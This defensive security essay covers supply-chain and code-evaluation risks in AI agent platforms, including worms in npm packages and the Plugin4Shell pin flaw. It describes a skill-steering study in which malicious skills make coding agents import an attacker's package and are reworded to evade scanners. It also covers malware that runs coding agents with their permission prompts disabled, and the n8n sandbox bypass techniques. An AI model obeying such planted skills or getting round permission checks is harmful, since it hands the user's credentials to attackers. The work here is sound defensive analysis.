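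Suppose the host and the plugin both use the time-zone package, and an attacker publishes a version that reads every environment variable and sends the values to a server. The plugin's copy finds no keys and can't reach the server, but the host's copy finds the model provider's API key and the user's email token and sends both. Tightening the plugin's permissions wouldn't prevent this. The per-package compartments described earlier would help, as would loading fewer packages or keeping the keys somewhere else.

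### How much risk the plugin sandbox removes

A rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. All of its inputs are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

- The host has 600 packages and the plugin has another 40.
- Each package has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being compromised in a way that reaches this installation.
- One package's compromise has no bearing on another's.
- The sandbox confines the plugin's 40 packages perfectly, even during installation.

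If each of *n* packages has a yearly chance *p*, the chance that at least one causes trouble is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

```
without a plugin sandbox:  1 - 0.9999^640 = about 6.2%
with a perfect one:        1 - 0.9999^600 = about 5.8%
```

Perfectly confining the plugin therefore removes only about a sixteenth of the risk from packages. The percentages depend heavily on the assumed rate. At 1 in 1,000, they would be 47.3% without confinement and 45.1% with it. At 1 in 100,000, they would be 0.64% and 0.60%. Confinement removes a small share of the risk at either rate because the host has fifteen times as many packages as the plugin.

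The sandbox reduces risk more if the plugin's packages are riskier than the host's, which is plausible when a stranger chose them. If they were ten times as risky, confining them would cut the total risk from 9.5% to 5.8%. The calculation also leaves out malicious plugin authors, who are the main reason to sandbox plugins.

The least realistic assumption is that packages are compromised independently, since one stolen account can compromise many of them on the same morning. For a given average rate per package, this clustering means that fewer years have any compromise, but more packages are compromised in the years that do.

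### Nx, ChainDrop and Tensorlake

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with millions of weekly downloads. According to the Nx team, the attackers had stolen the project's npm publishing token through a flaw in one of its GitHub workflows. A `postinstall` script in the malicious versions searched each machine for credentials and uploaded them to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. The script also looked for AI coding tools, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and ran them with their permission prompts switched off to search the disk for valuable files.

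A much larger attack began on 4 August 2026. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, reconstructed it for the security company StepSecurity. A worm is a program that spreads itself, and this one spread as follows:

1. The attacker took over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintained the caching package `keyv`, and added two files and a `preinstall` script to the package.
2. The project's own release process built version 6.0.0 and published it on npm at 09:35 UTC.
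3. When someone installed that version, the script downloaded Bun, a legitimate alternative to Node.js, and used it to run the worm.
4. The worm collected credentials for npm, GitHub, Amazon's cloud and other services, and sent them to the attacker in encrypted form.
5. Where it found credentials for publishing on npm, it released infected versions of the victim's own packages.

By 13:20 the worm had reached 2,212 versions of 444 packages. Only 11 of the packages were Wray's. Two days later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) counted more than 1,300 versions, with a combined 2 billion monthly downloads. The counts differ because investigators were compiling their lists during the attack.

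The download figures overstate the size of the attack. `keyv` has about 154 million downloads a week, but that covers all versions, and npm stopped offering the malicious 6.0.0 as the latest after roughly 100 minutes. That release was also a new major version, which npm's usual version ranges don't accept automatically. Wray's `flat-cache` was probably more dangerous in this respect, because its malicious version, 6.1.24, looked like a routine small update.

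Reviewers would have found nothing wrong with the functions in `keyv`, because its compiled library files were identical to those in the previous release. The attack consisted of the two added files and the script. The attacker had written a test to confirm that the script was present, as if it belonged there, but deleted the test before the release.

The attacker also planted a Claude Code hook and a Visual Studio Code task in the `keyv` repository. Someone who downloaded the source and opened it in either program could run the worm without installing a package.

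Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 a worm of the same family appeared in version 0.5.144 of a package for using services from Tensorlake, an AI company. Daws (2026), in *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK*, reports that the worm ran through a `preinstall` script. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reports that it could republish other packages. Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, lists its targets as Claude configuration files, Amazon cloud credentials and secrets for Kubernetes, a system for running containers. A developer building an agent platform could easily have all of these on one machine.

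### When a skill chooses the package

In those attacks, people or their build systems installed a package they already wanted. A coding agent can also choose packages itself, and a malicious skill can influence its choice. *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) calls this dependency steering. The attacker publishes a package and then a skill that leads the agent to use that package during ordinary work. A sandbox around plugin code doesn't prevent this, just as it doesn't prevent attacks that use other malicious instructions.

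Liu, Hsu and colleagues tested five open models on Python programming tasks. Their target was an invented package called `awesome_request`, named after the popular `requests`. They counted an attack as successful if the package appeared in the answer's import statements, installation commands or dependency list.

The simplest malicious skill only recommended the package. For the stronger version, a second model wrote a paragraph that looked like a company security rule and added it to a harmless skill. A scoring model rated how fully the coding model adopted the package, and the system saved the wording that worked and reused it in later attempts. The researchers then tested the finished skills on tasks they had kept out of this process.

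| Model | Simple recommendation | Optimised skill | Optimised skill on popular Stack Overflow questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 35% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 79% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 67% | 90% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 61% | 94% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 88% | 100% | 62% |

The first two columns of results use tasks a model wrote around popular packages. The rates are lower on questions from Stack Overflow, which are probably closer to normal use. The largest model was the easiest to steer in all three columns, perhaps because it follows instructions more closely.

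These models are small by current standards, and Liu, Hsu and colleagues did not test commercial agents. They measured only whether the model named the package, not whether the attack went on to compromise a machine. For the main results, they set the system to maximise success without regard to stealth, so the skills may be more conspicuous than a careful attacker's.

Even so, most of the scanners missed the skills. The researchers submitted five optimised skills, one for each model, to every tool. Two of the three scanners that use fixed rules flagged none, and the third rated all five as low risk. Of four tools that use a language model or another AI classifier, only Snyk's detected the skills. SandyClaw, a commercial service that runs a skill in a sandbox and monitors its behaviour, detected all five.

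The researchers then rewrote one skill using the reasons that Snyk and SandyClaw had given for flagging it. Snyk no longer reported a problem, and SandyClaw downgraded its verdict from malicious to suspicious. The rewritten skill still worked in 66% of tests, down from 90%.

Another of their experiments suggests a better defence. The attack kept working when the skill disguised the package's name, for example by splitting it into parts, but it failed completely when the name was missing or too well hidden. The agent needs the exact name before it can install anything, so the platform can check the name at that point, letting the agent install packages from an approved list and asking a person about any others. The platform doesn't have to recognise that the skill is malicious, but this check depends on the person looking up any unfamiliar package before approving it.

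### Turning off lifecycle scripts

OpenClaw is an example of careful installation. OpenClaw's *Plugin dependency resolution* lists the options it uses with npm's install command when it installs a plugin from npm. The most important is `--ignore-scripts`, which turns off lifecycle scripts. `--omit=dev` leaves out packages that only the plugin's developer needs, so fewer third-party packages are installed. The command also turns off npm's report on known vulnerabilities, so an operator who wants that report has to run it separately. OpenClaw gives each plugin its own installation folder, scans the folder before trusting the plugin, and deletes it when the user uninstalls the plugin.

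OpenClaw installs packages only when someone installs or updates a plugin. If a package is missing when the host starts, the plugin fails to load and the operator sees an error. This is a good rule because a host that fetched missing packages at start-up could pick up a malicious release during a routine restart.

Turning off install scripts would have stopped the malicious Nx, `keyv` and Tensorlake packages from running theirs. npm 12 blocks these scripts by default, but it had been out for only a few weeks when the ChainDrop worm appeared. The worm's success suggests that many developers and build servers were still using older versions or had allowed the scripts.

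An attacker can put the malicious code in the package itself, where it runs on import, as in MemTensor's OpenClaw plugin. Zanki notes in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that this malware arrived as compiled programs for several operating systems, so anyone who reviewed only the plugin's JavaScript would have missed most of it.

Installation can also run code without install scripts. OpenClaw's advisory GHSA-m3mh-3mpg-37hw describes a case that affected plugins and hooks installed from a local folder or archive. OpenClaw copied the files to a temporary folder and ran npm there with scripts turned off. But npm reads a settings file from the folder it runs in, and that file can set which program npm uses as Git, the version-control tool. A malicious plugin could include its own settings file and a dependency that npm had to fetch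 with Git. npm would then run the attacker's chosen program before OpenClaw loaded the plugin.

Version 2026.3.24 fixed the flaw, which arose because the installer took its configuration from the files it was installing. The general fix is to ignore or remove such configuration. OpenClaw now avoids the problem for local plugins by never running a package manager on them. It still runs npm inside the folders of plugins it downloads from Git repositories, so a reviewer should test whether npm applies a settings file there.

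### Lockfiles and bundled packages

A build server that runs `npm ci` installs exactly the versions recorded in a lockfile or stops with an error. If the calendar plugin's author had made a lockfile on 3 August, a build on 4 August would not have installed any of ChainDrop's new releases.

The lockfile records package versions without checking whether they are safe. If the author updates it while a malicious version is available, it records that version, and every later build installs the same malware. Reviewers therefore need to check changes to the lockfile, including new transitive packages.

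An author's lockfile does not control what the plugin's users install, because npm ignores an ordinary lockfile inside a published package. Authors could get around this by publishing a shrinkwrap file, a lockfile that npm would follow when it installed the package. OpenClaw's *Dependency locking* notes that npm 12 removed support for shrinkwrap files. That version made installation safer by blocking scripts, but authors can no longer use a shrinkwrap file to pin the whole dependency tree for users.

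The alternative is to bundle the packages, shipping copies of them inside the plugin. OpenClaw does this by default for the plugins it publishes. Its developers keep a reviewed lockfile with the source code, and a check before release rejects any package version that isn't in it. They then install the packages with scripts turned off and include the resulting files in the plugin, so every user gets the same code.

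With bundling, users don't get a security fix for a bundled package until the plugin's author publishes a new release. Bundling also concentrates the risk on the author's build machine, because if malware gets into the bundle there, every user receives it.

OpenClaw makes an exception for plugins with large or platform-specific files. These plugins pin their direct dependencies to exact versions, but npm still resolves the versions of transitive dependencies when the user installs the plugin.

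The main OpenClaw package doesn't bundle all of its dependencies and ships without a lockfile, so two people who install the same version on different days can end up with different packages in the host process, where a malicious one would do the most harm. An operator with several machines can avoid this by installing OpenClaw once in a container image, testing it, and running that same image on every machine, pinned by its content hash.

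OpenClaw's instructions for npm 12 include the option `--allow-scripts=openclaw`, which lets the main package run its script without giving its dependencies the same permission. Third-party plugin authors set their own policies on lockfiles and bundling, so an operator has to check each plugin.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

Plugins installed straight from a Git repository need a pin too. A marketplace can pin a plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code. Someone reviews that snapshot, and the agent should then install only that. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, showed that four major coding agents recorded the pin but never checked the installed code against it.

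The flaw arose because Git could confuse a branch, which is a named line of work in a repository, with a commit. Some hosting services allow branch names that look exactly like commit hashes. If a branch had the same name as the pinned hash an agent requested, Git could select the branch instead. Whoever controlled the repository could put different code on that branch and make it the default. The agent would install the new code and still report the reviewed commit. Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw involving a different name.

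AIR says the attack needs no click, because an agent can install the swapped plugin automatically. The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, which isn't unusual. AIR's earlier research covered 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, that had been vulnerable to hijacking through their repositories.

AIR sells a marketplace that it says was unaffected, so it has an interest in making the flaw sound serious. Its "millions of agents" refers to agents that were exposed, not attacked. There is good evidence for the flaw itself, since OpenAI's public changelog includes the fix.

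Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on 27 September:

| Product | Fixed version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes don't mention it |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.146.0 | The release notes mention the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No public sign of a fix |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it for most users |

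GitHub may have fixed Copilot since then, so users should check for a newer release. Neither Digital Matters nor the reports it cites found a CVE number, the standard identifier for a vulnerability. A company that uses CVE numbers to decide what to update could have missed the problem.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix in which the agent checks which commit it has fetched and stops if it differs from the pinned commit. A marketplace could block the main variant of the attack by accepting only repositories on GitHub, which refuses branch names that look like hashes, but this would not protect Gemini CLI.

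Any plugin installer should check the plugin's files against the recorded hash after the last step that could change them and before running them. Even then, a commit pin covers only the files in the plugin's repository. If npm fetches the plugin's 40 packages separately, they need their own pins.

### Waiting before installing a new release

An operator can set npm or pnpm, another package manager, to ignore versions published within the past few days. This gives other people time to find and remove a malicious release. It would have worked well against `keyv` 6.0.0, which someone publicly reported as compromised 43 minutes after its release. Two other infected releases were still the latest versions of their packages more than seven hours after the worm reached the packages' owners, so waiting several days is safer than waiting several hours.

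Malware can still be discovered if everyone waits to install new releases, because security companies examine new packages automatically. StepSecurity flagged the ChainDrop releases within minutes of publication. These automatic checks are less likely to catch malware that stays inactive until it reaches a particular victim.

Waiting also doesn't help if an attack goes unnoticed for long enough. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign of eight malicious packages that began in August 2023 but wasn't reported until October 2026.

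A waiting period also delays security fixes. Operators need a way to let an urgent fix through early, preferably after someone has read the change, since an attacker might label a malicious release as an urgent fix to skip the wait.

### Provenance and trusted publishing

Many npm attacks have started with a stolen publishing token. Trusted publishing removes the need for a long-lived token. The package's owner registers a GitHub workflow with npm, and npm then accepts releases from that workflow. npm can also attach provenance, a signed statement of which source code and workflow produced the release.

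Missing provenance can reveal that someone published a package with a stolen token. When attackers compromised the popular `axios` package in March 2026, they published the malicious version by hand, and its lack of provenance was the clearest warning sign. The malicious `keyv` 6.0.0 had valid provenance because the attacker controlled Wray's GitHub account and used the project's real workflow to build and publish it. A tool that accepted every package with valid provenance would have accepted it.

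Trusted publishing identifies the workflow that published a package but does not show that the right person started it. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that this problem occurred again in September, when the security company CloudSEK linked a compromised package with valid provenance to a campaign called GHAPPIER.

Package owners can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve each release, as long as the person who starts the release cannot switch off the requirement. They can also require signed commits. The malicious commits to `keyv` carried Wray's name but no signature, so a rule that rejected unsigned commits might have stopped or at least delayed the release. Users can't impose these rules on other people's packages, but they can prefer packages whose owners follow them.

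### What scanning misses

Scanners are good at spotting a sudden change, such as a caching package that gains a `preinstall` script and a large file of scrambled code. They limited ChainDrop's spread by flagging it early. But they can miss even malware that researchers have already documented. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security company Aikido found a known worm payload in four new npm releases that had passed npm's own malware scanning.

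OpenClaw scans packages at installation, so it can't examine code that a package downloads later or builds from strings while running. A clean result also doesn't cover the next version. The host should therefore scan every update before loading it, and treat a clean result as one reason among others to accept a package.

### Keeping secrets away from packages

The controls above make it less likely that a malicious package will run. An operator can also limit what the package can access if it does run. The user's SSH keys are the easiest to protect of the secrets listed in the calendar example, because the host doesn't need them and can run under a separate user account that cannot read them.

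The model provider's API key and the user's email and calendar tokens are harder to protect because the host has to use them. A gateway outside the host can hold the API key and add it to requests to the model provider, much as NemoClaw does. The broker and the tokens can also be moved to a small, separate process outside the host. If that process has 10 packages, the yearly chance that one of them is compromised and takes a token is about 0.1% under the earlier assumptions, compared with 5.8% when the broker shares a process with 600 packages.

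A malicious package in the host could still send requests to the broker and the gateway. While it was running, it could move the user's meetings or run up a bill with the model provider. But it could not steal the credentials and use them elsewhere, and the broker would record every request.

Build machines need the same care, because a worm can use their publishing credentials to spread. Short-lived credentials offer limited protection. Unit 42 found that ChainDrop could take them from the memory of a GitHub build server while a job was running. It is safer to install and test packages in a job that holds no credentials, then publish the finished files from a separate job that installs no packages.

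Revoking a stolen secret, the usual first step after a leak, could make a ChainDrop infection worse, because the worm left behind a program that watched the stolen GitHub token and attacked the machine when the token stopped working. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, therefore advises against revoking the token first. Cross reports that the Tensorlake version attacked by deleting the user's entire home folder. The operator should remove this program, then immediately revoke the token and replace every other credential the machine could reach. The Singapore agency also recommends rebuilding affected machines. On a machine that runs coding agents, the operator should check the agents' settings files for planted hooks before copying any projects to the rebuilt system.

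## Eval and other ways of turning text into code

Pinning and scanning deal with code that already exists as files. A program can also turn text into code while it runs. The danger depends mostly on who wrote the text and which process evaluates it.

### The forms it takes

A search for the word `eval` finds only some of the places where this happens.

| Form | What it does | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
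| `eval(text)` | Runs the text as JavaScript | The text may see the caller's local variables |
| `Function(text)` | Builds a function with the text as its body | It works with or without the word `new` |
| String timers | In a browser, `setTimeout` can run text after a delay | Node.js accepts only a function here |
| Node.js's `vm` calls | Compile and run text, with separate global variables if the caller wants them | They are no security boundary |
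| `import()` | Loads a module that the program chooses at run time | A `data:` address can contain the code itself |
| Template engines | Fill in the blanks in a document | Many compile the template into code first |
| Expression engines | Work out a value from a short formula | Some hand the formula to the language's own evaluator |
| Python's `eval` and `exec` | `eval` works out one expression, and `exec` runs whole statements | Taking away Python's built-in functions makes neither one safe |

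A program can also write text to a file and load it as code, or start `node` with the text as an argument. This limits what command approvals can do. OpenClaw warns that its approvals do not account for every way an interpreter loads code, so a user who approves `node report.js` also approves whatever that script loads.

JavaScript's `eval` can be called directly or indirectly, which determines the variables the text can use. A direct call, written `eval(text)`, runs the text inside the calling function, so it can use that function's variables. An indirect call, such as `(0, eval)(text)`, limits the text to global variables. Text passed to the `Function` constructor can use only global variables and any parameters the caller names.

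```
globalThis.minutes = 15;
function check() {
  const minutes = 45;
  console.log(eval("minutes > 30"));               // true
  console.log((0, eval)("minutes > 30"));          // false
  console.log(Function("return minutes > 30")());  // false
}
check();
```

The direct call finds the local value, 45, and the other two find the global value, 15. In an ordinary Node.js package, `require` is a local variable, so evaluated text can use it to load the file module only if it is evaluated directly. Indirect `eval` protects local variables, so some programmers regard it as the safe version. Indirectly evaluated text can still use the global `process` object, which holds the environment variables and can give access to Node.js's built-in modules.

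### Confined, in the host, or across the boundary

Suppose the calendar plugin lets the user hide short meetings with a rule such as `minutes > 30`. The expression is harmless, but a program that passes it to `eval` will also run any other code someone types in its place.

If the plugin evaluates the rule inside its own restricted process, the sandbox still applies. The kernel checks what the process does, regardless of whether the instructions came from a file or a string. A malicious rule could move the user's meetings, because the plugin is allowed to, but it could not read the SSH keys. The same holds in a virtual machine. The plugin's author should still avoid `eval`, because otherwise anyone who shares a rule with the user would get all of the plugin's permissions.

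Suppose the host's developers write a formula for reminders, `minutes - 10`, into the host's own code, and one of the host's 600 packages evaluates it. The formula runs with the host's full authority, like the rest of the host's code. It is safe because the developers wrote it and nobody else can change it. Text that a malicious package or an OpenClaw plugin evaluates in the host process has the same authority, because it runs outside any plugin sandbox.

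The boundary case looks the most innocent. The plugin runs in its restricted process and sends the broker this message:

```
{ "call": "events.filter", "rule": "minutes > 30" }
```

The broker confirms that the plugin may call `events.filter` and that the rule is a short string. The host then calls `eval` on the rule for each of the user's events. If the rule is `minutes > 30`, the result is a list of meetings longer than 30 minutes. If the plugin sends other code instead, the host runs that too, and the code can access the model provider's API key and the user's tokens. The plugin doesn't need to leave its process or exploit a flaw in the isolation mechanism, because the host runs the plugin's text outside the sandbox.

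The text may also reach an evaluator indirectly. The plugin could save the rule in its settings, and the host would evaluate it at the next start. Or the model could copy a "rule" from a stranger's meeting invitation into a tool call. These routes are easier to find by listing every evaluator in the host and tracing back to where its text can come from.

Some platforms deliberately evaluate text as code. OpenClaw has a browser feature that does this if an operator turns it on, and under its trust model the mere presence of such a feature is not a vulnerability. That position is fair when the operator writes the text, but less reassuring when the model writes it after reading a web page. OpenClaw also closes reports of prompt injection when the injection does not bypass a policy, login or sandbox.

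### What a scanner can see

These two lines are enough to defeat a review of a plugin's files:

```
const rule = await loadRule();
const keep = eval(rule);
```

A scanner can flag the second line, but it cannot examine the text, which isn't in the file. The server behind `loadRule` may return `minutes > 30` for a month and then something else. An author can also split code into fragments or encode it, then join or decode it only when the program runs. An analysis that follows values through the program can sometimes put the fragments back together, but no analysis of the files can recover text that a server has not sent yet.

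Before installation, a reviewer can judge what a plugin that evaluates text from outside can access, but not what it will do, and a content hash doesn't help with this. The reviewer should assume that the plugin will do whatever its permissions allow, and refuse it if that would be unacceptable. A package that the host loads runs with the host's own permissions, so evaluating text from outside is a good reason to reject the package or ask its author for a version without the evaluator.

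Cisco AI Defense's *plugin scanner* checks for `eval` and can also do a trial run. In the trial, it loads the plugin inside an OpenShell sandbox and replaces `fetch`, the usual function for web requests, with a recorder. The scan fails if the plugin makes a request outside its declared list. This can catch a plugin that fetches text at start-up. But the example configuration stops the trial after five seconds, and a plugin that waits for a particular date or user would pass.

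### OpenClaw's pattern scanner

OpenClaw added a scanner for plugins and skills in early 2026. The original version searched files for text patterns. It rated `eval(` and `new Function(` as critical, along with calls that run shell commands, names that cryptominers use, and any file that both read environment variables and contained signs of a network request.

The scanner covered only JavaScript and TypeScript. By default it stopped after 500 files, ignored files larger than 1 MB and skipped the `node_modules` folder. It would therefore have read the calendar plugin's own code but none of the plugin's 40 packages in that folder.

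Text patterns also produce false positives and false negatives. The pattern for `eval(` matches a comment warning against `eval()`, and it matches `redis.eval()`, which sends a script to a database and doesn't evaluate JavaScript in the plugin. It misses calls to `eval` under another name, and the pattern for `new Function(` misses `Function(` without `new`. The rule for environment variables would flag a calendar plugin that reads its token from an environment variable and then contacts the calendar company, as many legitimate plugins do.

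At first, a critical finding produced only a warning, and installation went ahead even if the scan failed. OSV later listed installation after a failed scan as a medium-severity vulnerability in *CVE-2026-41377* (2026). According to OpenClaw's release notes (2026), version 2026.3.31 began blocking installation after a critical finding or a failed scan, unless the user overrode the block.

False alarms then became a practical problem. In *Security Gates With No Keys*, Wu Long describes trying to install a community plugin called `openclaw-codex-app-server`. The scanner found a shell command in the plugin and blocked the installation, and the override flag didn't work. *CLI commands*, an older OpenClaw documentation page, describes that flag as an emergency option for false positives. OpenClaw's current installation guide uses the same plugin as an installation example.

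OpenClaw gave up blocking on patterns in June. According to OpenClaw's *2026.6.2 beta.1* (2026), an install policy that the operator controls replaced the scanner's enforcement. OpenClaw's *Install plugins* describes how this works now:

- If the policy returns "allow", the policy check lets the installation continue.
- If it returns "warn", OpenClaw prints the reasons and asks the user to confirm. A command that runs without a user present stops, unless it includes a flag that accepts policy warnings.
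- If it returns "block", or if the policy check fails, no flag overrides it. The old override flag still exists but does nothing.

The built-in patterns no longer decide whether a plugin gets installed. This is better for honest authors, but it leaves more of the work to the operator, who needs a useful policy. OSV's *CVE-2026-62193* (2026) describes installation routes that could skip the policy check in versions from 2026.6.5 until the fix in 2026.6.9.

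Before downloading a community plugin from ClawHub, OpenClaw also checks the marketplace's security record. It refuses a release that ClawHub has blocked, but a "Review" result is only informational and the installation continues.

ClawHub still publishes pattern findings, which can be hard to interpret. Its page for *OpenClaw Guardian* lists three critical findings: shell commands, dynamic code evaluation, and environment variables combined with network use. The same page shows that all 66 of VirusTotal's scanners rate the code as clean. Another review there is more useful than either result because it includes the fact that the plugin reads recent session messages and sends parts of them to a model provider.

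### Analysing instructions and code together

Skills are also hard for scanners to check because the instructions and the code may each look harmless on their own. *From Instructions to Exploits* describes a skill for editing presentations whose instructions end with a mandatory "backup" step. This step runs a short script on the finished file, and the script uploads whatever file it receives to an outside server. Backup steps and upload scripts are both normal, but together these two send the user's presentation to whoever controls the server.

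The paper's scanner, SCS, was built for such cases. It works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the skill's instructions into simple statements, such as "read this file" or "run this script", using a fixed list of operations. SCS sends invalid statements back to the model for correction.
2. SCS joins these statements to the bundled code in one graph, which shows where each piece of data goes.
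3. It labels each piece of data by how trustworthy its source is, how sensitive it is and which operations produced it. The labels follow the data through the graph.
4. Fixed rules flag dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data reaching a network request, or text from a hidden encoding reaching a function that runs code.

The last rule can catch some dynamic code evaluation that a search for `eval(` would miss, because it traces text to where that text runs as code.

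The researchers compared SCS with seven other tools on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. For tools that use a language model, the table gives the average over five models. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the accuracy and detection rates in the paper.

| Tool | Uses a language model? | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCS | Yes | 95.2% | 24% |
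| MalSkills | Yes | 93.7% | 60% |
| SkillFortify | No | 91.5% | 68% |
| Skill-Scanner | Yes | 89.7% | 53% |
| SkillSpector | Yes | 88.2% | 51% |
| A.I.G | Yes | 84.3% | 18% |
| SkillLeakBench | No | 47.0% | 16% |
| MASB | Yes | 36.1% | 19% |

SCS has the best detection rate, but a marketplace could not remove every skill it flags. Half of the test skills were malicious, compared with about 1% of skills on ClawHub. If SCS flagged 24% of ClawHub's harmless skills, false alarms would outnumber real detections by about 25 to one.

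SCS did much better than that in practice. It flagged 2,473 of the 66,157 skills, or 3.7%, and the researchers confirmed about a quarter of those as malicious. The harmless skills in the test may have been unusually hard to classify. The researchers reviewed only the skills that SCS flagged, so the number of malicious skills it missed can't be determined from the ClawHub figures.

SCS also reads files without running the skill. The researchers acknowledge that it may miss values that a program creates at run time. For example, it recognises a well-known credentials file by its path, but may not recognise the same secrets when the code builds the path at run time. It can also miss library functions outside its list. SCS is a good way to choose which skills a person should look at, but it does not solve the case of `loadRule`.

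### n8n's expression sandbox

The boundary case has caused serious flaws in real products. n8n is an open-source platform for automating work, and many companies use it to build agents. A user connects steps into a workflow, and almost any field in a step can contain a JavaScript expression between special markers. One harmless example converts an email address to lower case:

```
={{ $json.email.toLowerCase() }}
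```

n8n's server evaluates these expressions, so it needed a way to run a user's JavaScript without giving the user control of the server. Cohen (2026), in *n8n Sandbox Escape*, describes five layers of protection:

1. n8n gave expressions a selected set of global objects. Arrays and mathematical functions were available, but `eval`, `Function` and `require` were not.
2. It parsed each expression into a syntax tree, a structured description of the code's parts.
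3. It rewrote certain functions in the tree so that the keyword `this` could not lead to the real global object.
4. It checked the names of properties against a list of forbidden ones, such as `constructor`. If the name was in a variable, n8n inserted a check for when the code ran.
5. It turned the tree back into code and ran it.

Cohen, of Pillar Security, calls this design sophisticated, and it stopped the obvious attacks. But it recognised forbidden operations by their form in the syntax tree, and JavaScript has many ways to write the same operation. The property check covered names after a dot and names in ordinary quotation marks, but not names in backquotes. The rewriting of `this` covered ordinary functions, but not arrow functions, a shorter notation. Pillar's researchers used these gaps, together with a feature of the V8 engine that customises error reports, to reach the real global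 object, and could then run commands on the server.

They reported this on 21 December 2025, and two days later n8n released a fix that closed the gap for backquotes. On 24 December the researchers bypassed the fix with a standard JavaScript function that sets a property whose name it receives as an argument. n8n checked the names of properties that an expression accessed directly, but not function arguments, so the forbidden name passed as ordinary text. vm2's history follows the same pattern, with a fix for one route and then a report of another.

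Pillar worked with n8n on a broader fix, which appeared in version 2.4.0 in January 2026. The flaws (CVE-2026-25049) have the maximum severity score of 10. Cohen advises upgrading to 2.4.0 or later. Since that release is now almost a year old, operators should install the current version.

An attacker needed only permission to create or edit a workflow to read the key that n8n uses to encrypt stored credentials. The attacker could then decrypt all of them, including keys for model providers, databases and cloud accounts. Anyone who ran an affected version should replace the encryption key and all the stored credentials, because upgrading does not secure credentials that were already stolen. Cohen also warns about workflow templates that people share online. An imported template can contain a stranger's expressions, which makes it much like a plugin, even though it may look like a diagram.

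On n8n's cloud service, the researchers could see internal services, including some that handled secrets. Cohen writes that a malicious customer could potentially have reached other customers' data, but does not report that the researchers did so. The container limited the damage because it ran without administrator rights and could not contact the service that issues cloud credentials.

n8n has also been moving user code into task runners, which are separate processes. Version 2.0, released in December 2025, turned them on by default for Code steps, where users write longer scripts. The researchers' attack nevertheless worked on a 2.0.3 build of the cloud service, because n8n still evaluated the expressions in ordinary fields in its main process. Anyone who relies on runners should check which kinds of user code actually run there.

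### Flowise and text that only needed parsing

Flowise, another open-source tool for building agents, had a simpler flaw, CVE-2025-59528. One of its components connects an agent to an MCP server using settings that the user types into a field. These settings are only data, such as an address and a few options, but Flowise turned the text into an object by passing it to the `Function` constructor without a sandbox. Any JavaScript in the field therefore ran with the full privileges of the Flowise process. Version 3.0.6 fixed the flaw, which affected version 3.0.5.

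n8n's users wanted to write small programs, so n8n had a hard problem to solve. Flowise needed to read some settings, which a parser can do without running anything. Programmers sometimes use an evaluator for this because it accepts sloppy input, such as a missing quotation mark, which a strict JSON parser rejects. Some parsers are just as forgiving and still treat the input as data.

### Replacing or restricting the evaluator

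The calendar plugin's rule does not need JavaScript either. The plugin can send it as data:

```
{ "field": "minutes", "op": ">", "value": 30 }
```

The host can then apply the rule with a few lines of ordinary code:

```
const fields = new Map([["minutes", e => e.minutes],
                        ["title", e => e.title]]);
const ops = new Map([[">", (a, b) => a > b],
                     ["=", (a, b) => a === b]]);

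function matches(rule, event) {
  const read = fields.get(rule.field);
  const test = ops.get(rule.op);
  if (!read || !test) throw new Error("Unknown rule");
  return test(read(event), rule.value);
}
```

A rule can name only the two fields and two comparisons in these lists. If it names `constructor`, the host finds no such field and stops. Because the lists contain only useful operations, a forgotten entry breaks a feature without allowing a dangerous operation, whereas n8n's design had to forbid every dangerous operation. The broker should also confirm that `value` is a number or a short string.

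If users want to combine conditions or do arithmetic, the host can use a small expression language with its own parser. Google's Common Expression Language, for example, is designed so that every expression finishes. The builder still has to be careful with the functions and objects the language can reach, which is where SCI, the Clojure interpreter described earlier, went wrong.

Other remedies keep the evaluator and limit it.

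| Remedy | What it breaks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rules as data, or a small expression language | Rules that rely on full JavaScript | Mistakes in the functions the host offers, and expressions that take too long |
| Node.js's switch against code from strings | Packages that compile templates or validation rules into functions | `vm` calls, `import()`, code in files, and new processes |
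| Content security policy | Web pages that compile templates in the browser | Everything outside the web page |
| Restricted evaluator in the host process | Code that needs missing or frozen objects | Endless loops, engine flaws, and objects that grant too much |
| Separate process without secrets | Rules that need immediate access to the host's objects | Misuse of the data it receives, and false answers |

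The Node.js switch `--disallow-code-generation-from-strings` makes `eval` and the `Function` constructor throw an error. In the boundary case, the host would fail to evaluate the plugin's rule, which is much better than running it. But the switch applies to the whole process, and one of the host's 600 packages may well need these functions. Ajv, a popular library for checking data against a schema, normally builds its checks with the `Function` constructor. It can also generate them in advance, so a builder may be able to keep the library and still use the switch. Running the host's tests with the switch on is an easy way to find out which packages depend on evaluation.

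The switch does little against a malicious package. The package already runs in the host, where it can use `vm`, import a `data:` URL or start another Node.js process. It can also read the environment variables without turning any text into code.

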